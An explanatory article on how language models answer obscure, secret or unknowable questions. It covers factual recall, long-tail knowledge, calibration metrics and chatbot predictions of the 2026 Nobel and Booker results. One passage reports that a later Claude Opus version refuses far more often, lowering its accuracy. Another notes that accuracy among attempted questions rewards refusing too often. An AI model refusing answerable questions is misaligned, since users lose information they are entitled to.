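# How Language Models Answer Obscure, Undisclosed and Unknowable Factual Questions

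## Kinds of missing answer and how calibration is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and companies turn it into chatbots that people use for tasks such as looking up facts. Chatbots work well for well-known facts, and a current one will almost certainly give the right answer if asked for the capital of Peru or the author of *Emma*. They work less well when a fact is hard to find, is being kept secret or has not been settled yet, or when the question is about something that does not exist. For example, no document contains the answer to "Who will win the next Nobel Prize in Literature?", but a chatbot can still reply with a name, or with a list of names and odds.

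A model asked such a question may hallucinate, which means it presents a false statement as fact. It may instead abstain, or decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know" or that the information is not public. Or it may answer and state its confidence, either as a probability or in words. Stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 70% of answers given with 70% confidence should be right.

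### How a model recalls a fact

Without search or documents to read, a model has only the knowledge stored in its parameters during training. Parameters are the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the network, and researchers call this stored knowledge parametric knowledge. It contains little or nothing from after the training cutoff, the date at which the training text effectively ends.

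To answer a question, the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP processes each position separately. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation to choose the next one.

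Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. For example, the unfinished sentence "Beats Music is owned by" should continue with "Apple". In the early layers, the vector at the end of "Beats Music" gathers information related to the company. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reaches the last position. In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the company's vector. To test this, the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the predicted answer dropped by up to 60%.

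They looked only at queries the models got right, so their account covers only successful recall. Researchers also still disagree about where the facts are stored. A common view is that the weight matrices act as a kind of lookup memory, but Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that in a one-layer model the token vectors themselves can carry the facts, with the MLP only selecting the fact that the relation specifies.

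On either view, the last step assigns a probability to every token, whether or not training stored the fact. If the subject's vector yields nothing definite, some name will still rank highest, probably one of the right general type. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and it appears only if training has made it a likely continuation.

### Why rare facts get lost

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted made-up passages into the training text of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model. One passage was about the fortieth government of Mars. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability of the correct completion rose sharply, then fell as training moved on to other text. The gains from repeated encounters accumulate only if each encounter comes before the gain from the previous one has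 disappeared.

Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" from the fitted forgetting curves. If a fact appears at intervals longer than this threshold, its probability never builds up enough for the model to give it as an answer, however long training runs. They observed the jump and the decay directly, but the threshold is a hypothesis, and the models had only 1 and 7 billion parameters.

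*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes knowledge in web text as long-tailed, with a few items appearing everywhere and most appearing infrequently. The facts at the far end of the tail occur exactly once. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls these monofacts, and theorists have linked them mathematically to hallucination.

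Researchers had already noticed that models do better on facts that appear often in their training text, and two studies from 2022 measured the effect at scale. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The count is crude, because only a third of the 300 documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

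The rare questions were apparently no harder than the others, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the rare ones. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents in the first run, so having more relevant documents in the training data probably causes higher accuracy.

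*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measures popularity by Wikipedia page views. Its test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, got 35% right overall. On the 4,000 least popular questions it got 19%, against 15% and 16% for open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's nationality can often be guessed from their name, and "red" is a decent answer to many questions about colour.

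The two groups disagree less about scale than it sounds. Mallen and colleagues saw almost no benefit from larger models on unpopular facts, while Kandpal and colleagues called the benefit large. But Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rises linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points. By extending that line, they estimated that matching human performance would take more than 10^18 parameters, though their introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15. Even the lower figure is about 600 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

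Models have improved a great deal since, and the slope is still there. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results against bibliographic databases. For 16 of the models they fitted

recall quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀P + 0.46 · log₁₀S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Dividing 0.46 by 1.48 gives a rough exchange rate: ten times as much literature on a topic helps about as much as doubling the size of the model. The formula explains 60% of the variation, so plenty else matters too. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

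When recall fails, small models can repeat the same book or author name. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B, another small model, produced an author named Smith for all 24 topics.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,400 facts in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tiers no longer separate good models from each other. In the hardest, the best models reach 22–28%, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points overall. Among 100 open models, a later release date brought no detectable improvement after Li accounted for size. In reasoning, by contrast, small new models keep overtaking large old ones. A model cannot work out a fact such as a founding year, so if it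 hasn't learned the fact, the practical remedy is search. Mallen and colleagues found in 2022 that a 2.7-billion-parameter model with retrieved Wikipedia passages beat GPT-3 on the least popular questions.

### Six reasons why an answer is missing

Search helps with rare facts because the answer is out there somewhere. For other questions it isn't, and the right reply changes accordingly.

| Why the answer is missing | Example | A good reply |
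|---|---|---|
| Obscure: on public record but rarely mentioned | In what year did the USTC Hackergame, a Chinese university's hacking contest, begin? | The year (2014) with a stated confidence; failing that, a search, or "I don't know" and where to look |
| Changing, or differing between sources | How many people live in Lagos? | A range, with dates and sources, and the reason the figures differ |
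| Undisclosed: someone knows but has not published it | Which books are on the shortlist that a prize jury has agreed but not announced? | The list is not public; when the jury will publish it; any guess clearly marked as one |
| Undecided: nobody can know yet | Who will win the men's football World Cup in 2030? | Probabilities for the leading teams |
| Never recorded | What did Shakespeare eat on his thirtieth birthday? | No record survives; at most, what people of his time and place usually ate |
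| False premise: the question takes something untrue for granted | Who won the 2019 Nobel Prize in Mathematics? | No such prize exists; Karen Uhlenbeck won the Abel Prize, a major mathematics award, that year |

"I don't know" is a fine reply to the Hackergame question but a poor one to the question about the Nobel Prize for mathematics, because it leaves the user believing that the prize exists. It is also a weak reply to the World Cup question. Nobody knows who will win, but some teams are much more likely to win than others, and a model that abstains omits that information.

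Earlier papers classify unanswerable questions differently. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) has five categories, including philosophical questions and speculation about the future, and recommends expressing uncertainty for all of them. *AbstentionBench* (2025) has six, including false premises, stale information and "answer unknown", defined as having no documented, commonly agreed answer. That last category can include questions about a secret shortlist, a future match and Shakespeare's birthday dinner. Grouping these questions together does little harm when deciding whether to abstain, but it does harm when deciding what else to put in the reply.

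A question can also move between rows, depending on the model and the date. Li reports that in May 2024 GPT-4o recognized the Hackergame but invented names for its challenges, while nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. A shortlist stops being secret on the day it is announced, but a model whose training ended the month before has no record of the announcement. Without search, it will be wrong if it says the shortlist is "not yet public".

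In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make a coarser version of these distinctions. They gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and had them either answer each question or label it as having no definite answer or as having an answer beyond the model's reach. The first label calls for asking the user to clarify, the second for a search or another tool. They scored each label with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only when a model catches most cases and raises few false alarms. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 at spotting questions with no definite answer and 29 at spotting those beyond its reach. Extended reasoning often lowered the second score, in one large Qwen3 model from 84.8 to 0 on mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning leads models to assume a solution exists, and so to attribute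 failure to a defect in the question.

### Scoring answers, abstentions and confidence

Suppose a model is asked twelve questions, abstains on two, and answers six of the other ten correctly. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions, including abstentions, that the model answers correctly, here 6/12, or 50%. *Accuracy among attempted questions* excludes abstentions, which gives 6/10, or 60%.

Plain accuracy and accuracy among attempted questions can both mislead. Li's test uses plain accuracy, and on it Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 61.9% for version 4.8. The later version refuses far more often, and Li thinks this explains the drop better than lost knowledge does. Accuracy among attempted questions can instead reward refusing too often, since a model can score 100% by answering one easy question and abstaining on everything else. Some tests avoid this by subtracting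 points for wrong answers.

Neither number uses stated confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition: a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level p, the probability that an answer is right, given that its confidence is p, equals p. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. With a finite set of answers, one sorts them into groups (bins) of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. Here are the ten answers, with confidences filled in:

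| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.08 | 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 0.88 |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 |

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the answers. In this example it is 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.17, where zero is perfect. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Here the model is overconfident in the top two groups and underconfident in the bottom one.

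The *Brier score* is calculated without sorting answers into groups. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For yes-or-no outcomes, it is now usually the average of (p − y)² over all the answers, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, while a wrong one at 90% adds 0.81. The last column of the table adds up to 2.31, with more than a third coming from the single wrong answer at 90%. Dividing the total by ten gives a Brier score of 0.231.

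Squaring the error means that a model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is q and the model reports p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is lowest at p = q and rises if the model overstates or understates the probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

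ECE lacks the property and is easy to game. Suppose the model had put 60% on all ten answers. Six are right, so its ECE would be zero, although its confidence would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always gives zero ECE. The Brier score would get slightly worse, rising from 0.231 for the original, uneven confidences to (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.240.

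ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If all ten original answers go into one bin, the average confidence is 69% and 60% are right, so the ECE is 0.09 instead of 0.17, because the underconfident answers now offset some of the overconfident ones. Ten answers are also far too few to judge calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model gave three answers at 60% confidence, it would still get one or none right about 35% of the time.

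Leaving abstentions out of the scoring makes a model that declines all the hard questions look better than it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses four-way multiple-choice questions, therefore scores a refusal as a random pick at 25% confidence. Its prompt asks the model to state its confidence. The alternative is to read confidence from the model's internal token probabilities, which companies often don't expose. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that a stated confidence may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

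### Knowing little and knowing much

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still know very little. If a model answers 100 obscure questions with 10% confidence in each answer and gets 10 right, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.09. If a second model answers with 100% confidence every time and gets 85 right, its ECE and Brier score are both 0.15. Lower is better on both measures, so the first model scores better despite getting far fewer answers right. Neither measure can be interpreted properly without accuracy.

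Real systems show milder versions of this. Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer image classifier with a modern 110-layer one. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old one's closely matched. In ConfidenceBench, which covers 15 language models and 200 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate at 82.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, though both models' scores round to 0.103. The human volunteer is a clearer example. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer got only 70.5% right but still scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with 25% confidence in each guess, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

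One category in that test contains questions such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. The stronger models mostly reported 25% confidence on these, the level of a blind guess, but were right far more often than that. They were underconfident, presumably because some kiosk colours are more likely than others.

Good calibration does not guarantee sensible abstention either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on three sets of exam, science and mathematics questions while raising the penalty for wrong answers. A higher penalty should make a model decline more of the questions it is unsure about. The models' stated confidence stayed as informative as before, but they did not use it to decide when to abstain.

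## The 2026 Nobel Prize in Literature: bookmakers' odds and nine chatbots' guesses

On 8 October 2026 the Swedish Academy awarded the Nobel Prize in Literature to Anne Carson, a Canadian poet and essayist. Nine days earlier the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle had published the guesses of nine chatbots. Their favourite was the Chinese novelist Can Xue, who was also the bookmakers' favourite. Nobody outside the Academy could be certain of the winner before the announcement, so a good answer to "who will win?" had to give probabilities, and betting odds were the easiest ones to find.

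### What the Academy publishes and what it keeps secret

The Academy invites nominations from eligible people, such as professors of literature, past laureates and the presidents of writers' associations. Nominations close at the end of January. A small committee cuts the list to about twenty names in spring and about five by early summer. The Academy's members spend the summer reading those writers' books and vote in October. The winner needs more than half of the votes.

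The Nobel Foundation's statutes keep the nominations, and the opinions written about them, secret for at least 50 years. The Academy publishes only the announcement date, the prize money (12 million Swedish kronor in 2026, about $1.2 million) and finally the winner's name with a one-sentence reason. The reason for Carson's prize, according to Xinhua's *2026 Nobel Prize in Literature goes to Canadian writer Anne Carson* (2026), was a body of work "in playful dialogue with the classical tradition". Other literary prizes are more open. The Los Angeles Times' *Handicapping the Nobel Prize in literature* (2011) gives the examples of the National Book Award, which publishes its finalists, and the Man Booker Prize (now the Booker), which publishes a longlist and then a shortlist.

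In September, the shortlist is an undisclosed fact that the members know, so a chatbot can correctly call it secret. The members have not yet voted on a winner, so it is slightly wrong to call the winner's name secret.

With no public nominations to report, newspapers turn to betting odds. In Argentina, Gigena (2026), in *Semana del Nobel*, called the betting houses the "thermometer" of the days before the award. But bookmakers are outsiders too. According to LAist, Magnus Puke, who used to compile the list for the British bookmaker Ladbrokes, talked to literary contacts, read online forums and watched Twitter. His successor uses much the same methods. Once betting opens, bookmakers also adjust the odds to the money coming in. The Los Angeles Times article concludes that the odds reflect which authors seem likely to readers and bettors, rather than anyone's actual chances of winning.

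Readers and bettors can be right, so that is a little too dismissive. But it does mean a chatbot quoting the odds is repeating an informed public guess, not a leak from the Academy.

### The odds depend on the bookmaker and the day

The odds on Can Xue depend on the bookmaker and the date. Many of the figures in the press come from Literary Hub's *Here are the bookies’ odds for the 2026 Nobel Prize in Literature* (2026), a roundup dated 29 September by Emily Temple, the site's managing editor. She took her odds from Ladbrokes, where Can Xue led at 10/1. *Ladbrokes lists Anne Carson at 33/1 for Nobel Prize* (Turner, 2026) gives Carson's odds from the same roundup.

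The odds were different a week later. Actu Alt Plus' *Nobel de littérature 2026* (2026), an article on a French news site, reported that Betsson, a Swedish-founded bookmaker, had Can Xue at 5.00 and Carson second at 7.00 on 6 October. Российская газета's *Нобелевская премия по литературе в 2026 году* (2026), published the same day by a Russian government newspaper, also has Can Xue at 5.00. It cites the comparison site Nicer Odds and adds a top ten from another bookmaker, Bethard, that does not include Carson.

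Bookmakers' odds can be written as fractions, such as 10/1, or as decimals, such as 5.00. At 10/1, a winning £1 bet earns £10, plus the £1 stake back. At 5.00, it pays £5, including the stake. Either kind of odds converts to an implied probability, the chance of winning at which the bet would break even on average. A £1 bet that pays back d pounds with probability p returns p × d pounds on average, which equals the £1 stake when p = 1/d. So 5.00 implies 1/5, or 20%. Fractional odds of a/b equal decimal odds of a/b + 1, so their implied probability is b/(a + b), and 10/1 implies 1/11, or 9.1%.

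| Prices from | Date | Can Xue | Anne Carson | Haruki Murakami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladbrokes | 29 September | 10/1 (9.1%) | 33/1 (2.9%) | 14/1 (6.7%) |
| Betsson | 6 October | 5.00 (20%) | 7.00 (14.3%) | 19.00 (5.3%) |
| Nicer Odds | 6 October | 5.00 (20%) | not given | 15.00 (6.7%) |
| Bethard | 6 October | 5.00 (20%) | not in the top ten | 19.00 (5.3%) |

Can Xue's implied chance is about twice as high at Betsson as at Ladbrokes. Carson's is five times as high, and she is the second favourite at Betsson but an outsider at Ladbrokes. Some of the gap may come from the week between the two lists and some from the firms themselves. 15min's *Kas laimės Nobelio literatūros premiją* (2026), from Lithuania, and La Repubblica's *Nobel per la letteratura 2026* (2026), from Italy, both named Carson and Can Xue as the two favourites, which matches Betsson's odds but not Ladbrokes'. The one Russian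 article is inconsistent, with Murakami second at 15.00 in its text and ninth at 19.00 in its table.

Copying adds to the confusion, because reports that repeat the odds tend to omit the bookmaker's name and the date. Temple remarked that nobody in 2026 was as strongly favoured as the previous year's winner, László Krasznahorkai, had been at 6/1. In Poland, Rzeczpospolita's *Nagroda Nobla z literatury 2026. Szanse Polaka szacuje się na 33/1* (2026) attributes this remark to "the bookmakers", but it holds only for Ladbrokes. Betsson had Can Xue at 5.00, which is equivalent to 4/1 and therefore shorter than Krasznahorkai's odds. The article also prints Murakami's 14/1 as "14,1", which a Polish reader would take for the decimal number 14.1.

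Turner's article went online at 11:23 UTC on 8 October and describes the announcement as still to come, although Carson had already won. ABC News' *Canadian poet who combines classical and modern wins Nobel Prize in Literature* (2026) had carried the Associated Press alert about a quarter of an hour earlier. A chatbot that searched the web that afternoon could have found both pages.

### The bookmaker's margin

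Implied probabilities are too high on average, because bookmakers build in a profit. Fair decimal odds on a coin toss are 2.00 for each side. A bookmaker might offer 1.90 instead, which implies a probability of 52.6% for each side, or about 105% in total. The excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin. If customers stake £100 on each side, the bookmaker takes in £200 and pays out £190 whichever way the coin lands.

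The margin can be much larger when the list has dozens of writers. *Here are the bookies' odds for the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature* (Temple, 2025) used prices from Nicer Odds. The implied probabilities of 26 writers on that list, all at 14/1 or longer, add up to about 115%. Krasznahorkai's 6/1 adds 14.3 points, for a total of at least 129%.

The simplest correction is to divide each implied probability by the total, which reduces Krasznahorkai's 14.3% to 11% at most. This is rough, because it shrinks every probability in the same proportion, whereas bookmakers usually take a bigger margin on outsiders than on favourites. It also needs the full list. The probabilities implied by Bethard's ten prices leave out everybody below tenth place, so their total of only 86% isn't evidence that the bookmaker was offering bettors a bargain.

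### How much past odds were worth

By Actu Alt Plus' count, the bookmakers' favourite won none of the nine prizes between 2016 and 2025 for which odds are known. Bob Dylan was at 50/1 with Ladbrokes in 2016 and Han Kang at 33/1 in 2024. Abdulrazak Gurnah, the 2021 winner, wasn't on Ladbrokes' list.

This run of losses is quite compatible with decent odds. If the favourite had a 15% chance every year, the probability of nine losses in a row would be 0.85⁹, or about 23%. Can Xue's defeat makes it ten, which lowers the probability to about 20%. The run would be hard to reconcile with odds that gave the favourite 50% each year, since the probability of ten losses would then be about one in a thousand.

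The lists do seem to contain some information. Jon Fosse in 2023 and Krasznahorkai in 2025 were both second favourites, at 5/1 and 6/1. Betsson's *Nobel Prize in Literature* (2024) reports that the two previous winners were both among the firm's top three, and Betsson's *Odds Favorites for the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature* (2025) lists Krasznahorkai second, behind the Australian novelist Gerald Murnane. A bookmaker's press releases are not neutral records, but these placings were public before the results. Carson's second place in 2026 is another example. Picking names at random from the world's well-known writers would do far worse.

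Whether a winner counts as a success for the bookmakers depends on which list of odds is used. The Chinese journalist 王 (2026), in *残雪再次领跑，2026诺贝尔文学奖还有哪些可能*, includes Louise Glück, the 2020 winner, among recent laureates who had ranked near the top. But Ladbrokes had her at only 25/1, according to Literary Hub's *Here are the bookies’ odds for the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature* (2021).

### What the nine chatbots answered

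Deutsche Welle's nine chatbots were mostly American, with one each from China, Europe and Africa. The Chilean channel 24 Horas carried the article as *Nueve chatbots predicen los Nobel 2026* (2026). According to this version, Deutsche Welle asked the chatbots who they would give the year's prizes to, and why. According to a Serbian version, *Od lekova za mršavljenje do kineske književnosti* (2026), the question was who *will* win. The answers to these questions could differ, since a chatbot could choose Can Xue as the most deserving writer and still think Carson more likely to win. The chatbots were not asked for probabilities in either version, so the names and reasons they gave can't be used to compute a calibration error.

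Five of the eight chatbots that Deutsche Welle counted chose Can Xue for the literature prize. There was also a clear favourite for chemistry, and most of the chatbots agreed on the field for medicine, but they were more divided on physics, and none of the favourites won.

| Prize | The chatbots' favourite | Chatbots choosing it | What won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Daniel Drucker, Jens Juul Holst and Svetlana Mojsov, for work on GLP-1, the gut hormone behind drugs such as Ozempic | 5, and a sixth chose the same field | A tool that uses light to study the brain |
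| Physics | Nicola Spaldin, for multiferroics, materials that are for example both magnetic and electrically ordered | 4 | Francis Halzen's work on neutrinos |
| Chemistry | David Liu, for methods of rewriting single letters of DNA | 5 | Work on mirror-image molecules |
| Literature | Can Xue | 5 of 8 | Anne Carson |

ABC News reported the medicine, chemistry and literature results, and Fortune names Halzen as the physics winner. The chatbots disagreed on the Peace Prize. Their suggestions included the anti-nuclear campaign ICAN, the Russian human rights organisation Memorial and the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

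Deutsche Welle treats the Peace suggestions as a sign of the chatbots' limits, because ICAN and Memorial have already won the prize and Thunberg has won the Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel. But none of this makes them ineligible. Wangari Maathai, the Kenyan environmentalist, won the Right Livelihood Award in 1984 and the Nobel Peace Prize in 2004. The International Committee of the Red Cross won the Peace Prize in 1917, 1944 and 1963, and the UN's refugee agency won it in 1954 and 1981. They are the only repeat winners, so ICAN and Memorial were unlikely to win again, but naming them wasn't a factual error.

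ChatGPT's list included a winner of the Nobel Prize in mathematics, which does not exist. The false premise apparently came from the chatbot and not from the question, as mathematics is not among the categories in Deutsche Welle's article. Microsoft's Copilot proposed a candidate who had died, although the rules allow a posthumous award only if the winner dies after the announcement. Both errors are more serious than choosing Can Xue, because anyone could have caught them in September, when the winner in literature could not yet be looked up.

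### Why agreement among chatbots is weak evidence

Can Xue got five out of eight votes, but the chatbots had probably read much the same material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from well-read people who had each studied the field separately. Deutsche Welle notes that the chatbots rely on public clues such as citation counts, specialist prizes, press coverage and lists of predictions. Many of their science favourites appear on a list by the data company Clarivate, which each year names highly cited researchers as possible laureates.

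For literature, the obvious counterpart is the betting odds. The chatbots can hardly have used Temple's 2026 roundup, which came out on the same day as Deutsche Welle's article. But Can Xue had already topped the odds in 2019 and was one of Betsson's two favourites in 2024, so the training data could have included several years of articles calling her a favourite. A chatbot with search could have found more. Deutsche Welle did not trace any answer to its source, so it is likely but unconfirmed that the chatbots drew on the same coverage.

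If Can Xue weren't on the Academy's shortlist, the public articles about her would be the same, and the chatbots would presumably have named her just as often. Suppose, generously, that the probability of the chatbots' vote is 60% if she is going to win and 55% if she is not. Someone who gave her an 11% chance before seeing the vote should then raise it to about 12%.

Statisticians have a formula for the related problem of averaging several people's estimates. If n forecasters are equally good and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With an illustrative correlation of 0.8, eight forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and even a correlation of 0.3 would make them equivalent to fewer than three.

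The bookmakers' odds are not an independent check on the chatbots' guesses either, because chatbots learn from journalists who report the odds. Bookmakers compile the odds from what readers and critics say, and none of these people have seen the shortlist.

Evidence from outside this circle, such as an argument about what the Academy tends to reward, would have been more useful. 王's article, published two days before the announcement, makes such an argument. It presents Carson as a perfect candidate because she connects contemporary writing with the classical tradition, in a year when the *Odyssey* was popular. The Academy's citation praised her for nearly the same thing. The article discusses many other writers, so this one match may have been luck, but the argument for Carson does not depend on the odds.

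### What one wrong guess shows

Carson's win does not show that the chatbots or the bookmakers were badly calibrated. Anyone who gave Can Xue a 20% chance expected her to lose four times out of five. Judging whether 20% was right takes many such forecasts, which forecasting tournaments provide.

A single result can still favour one forecast over another. Betsson's price implied a 14.3% chance for Carson and Ladbrokes' implied 2.9%, so the outcome was about five times as probable under Betsson's odds as under Ladbrokes'. That is some evidence for Betsson's list, but the list reflected an extra week of betting, and a single surprise the following year could reverse the comparison.

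The same reasoning applies to the chatbots' four failed favourites. If each had a 20% chance, all four would lose about 41% of the time, assuming the prizes are independent. If each had a 50% chance, all four would lose only 6% of the time. The results therefore count against a chatbot that was confident in all four, but are little evidence about one that was not. One chatbot called the three GLP-1 researchers the safest bet in years, but without a number we can't tell how wrong it was. That phrase could describe a 30% chance if the favourites in most years have no more than 15%.

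### A good answer to the odds question

Suppose that on 7 October 2026 a user asked a chatbot with web search for the odds on the literature prize. A good answer might read:

Bookmakers' odds differ. On 6 October, Betsson reportedly had Can Xue as favourite at 5.00 and Anne Carson second at 7.00, which implies chances of 20% and 14% before correcting for the bookmaker's margin. On 29 September, Ladbrokes reportedly had Can Xue at 10/1 (9%) and Carson at 33/1 (3%). Prices may have changed since. A rough estimate from these prices is 11% for Can Xue, 7% for Carson and a little over 80% for somebody else. The Swedish Academy's shortlist is secret, and there is no sign that the bookmakers have seen it. The Academy will announce the winner on 8 October, at 1 p.m. Stockholm time at the earliest.

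The first paragraph contains only published figures, each with a bookmaker and a date so the user can check it. The second covers what is secret and when that will change. The estimate comes last and is labeled as an estimate. It is the average of the two bookmakers' figures, corrected on the assumption that each full list adds up to 130%, which is close to the minimum for the 2025 list. The corrected figures for Can Xue are 15% from Betsson and 7% from Ladbrokes, and those for Carson are 11% and 2%. Giving Betsson more weight would raise both estimates, but each writer would still be more likely to lose than to win.

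A shorter reply could leave out Ladbrokes or the arithmetic, but it would still need the date, because the answer went out of date within a day. After the announcement, the right reply was that Carson had won. A chatbot without search might go on quoting odds, much as another chatbot denied that María Corina Machado had just won the Peace Prize.

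## The 2026 Booker longlist: four chatbots given the same question

*Battle of the Bots* (2026), a post on the book blog The Readers Room, ran a similar test in July 2026. It asked Gemini, Perplexity, Claude and ChatGPT which 13 books they thought would make the longlist for the Booker Prize, which goes each year to a novel written in English and published in the UK or Ireland. The judges narrow the longlist to a shortlist of six, then choose a winner. Unlike Deutsche Welle, the blog printed its prompt and every reply in full, so readers can see how each chatbot handled not knowing the answer.

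The blog posted the replies around 17 July, eleven days before the announcement. The judges may already have settled the list by then, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was undisclosed or undecided. The prompt gave the eligibility rules but mistakenly ended the publication window on 20 September instead of 30 September. Perplexity, Claude and ChatGPT still used the right date. The prompt contained no request for confidence levels, so it was up to the chatbots how to express uncertainty.

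### How each chatbot handled not knowing

Gemini wrote that it could not predict the list because the judges' choices stay secret until the announcement, then predicted 13 titles in a table with publishers and dates. It could not have known the list, which is presumably what the disclaimer meant, but the table did not distinguish strong candidates from weak ones.

Perplexity called its 13 titles "an informed forecast rather than a claim about the actual longlist". This disclaimer is shorter and more accurate than Gemini's, but it also applies equally to all 13 books.

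Claude also opened with a disclaimer, calling its list a speculative guess and "not a leak". It gave nine titles with a reason for each, and called *John of John*, by the former winner Douglas Stuart, "the closest thing to a lock this year". For the last four places it mostly described types of book: a big Irish novel, perhaps by Kevin Barry; a debut; a book by an African, South Asian or Caribbean writer; and one more big transatlantic name. It said these four were much shakier than the first nine and that its search had found least on debuts and Commonwealth writers.

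Claude called it "near-certain" that the longlist would include an African, South Asian or Caribbean writer, but said that it had no confirmed title. A reader can use both the prediction and the admission that Claude didn't know the title.

In its table, ChatGPT rated its confidence in each book out of five stars. Two entries got all five: *Parade* by Rachel Cusk and an "untitled novel" by Deborah Levy. Eleven of the 13 entries had no title, and most of those were just "new novel" next to a well-known author's name. The two books with titles came out too early to qualify, *Parade* in 2024 and Ocean Vuong's *The Emperor of Gladness* in May 2025. ChatGPT had predicted Vuong's novel for the previous year's longlist, according to *2025 Booker Prize Longlist Predictions* (Jen, 2025), a post by the blogger who runs the contest. Its reserve list for 2026 included Patricia Lockwood, one of the judges.

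### One disclaimer or a probability for each book

A general disclaimer is useful because someone who knows nothing about the Booker might otherwise take Gemini's table for the real longlist. One sentence is enough for that, but the same sentence could accompany a good list or a terrible one. A reader who has time for only three of the 13 novels before the announcement also needs to know which three are most likely to be longlisted.

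Some invented probabilities show how much this can matter. If Claude had given each of its nine titles a 20% chance, it would have expected 1.8 of them to make the longlist. If it had given its first three titles 40% each and the other six 10% each, it would also have expected 1.8. Two of the nine actually made the list, the first and the third. The flat forecast would therefore have had a Brier score of 0.173 and the uneven one 0.104, where lower is better.

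The uneven forecast would have scored worse, at 0.238, if both successes had come from the bottom six. Giving each book its own probability helps only if the chatbot has some idea which books are stronger, and a single list is little evidence that Claude does.

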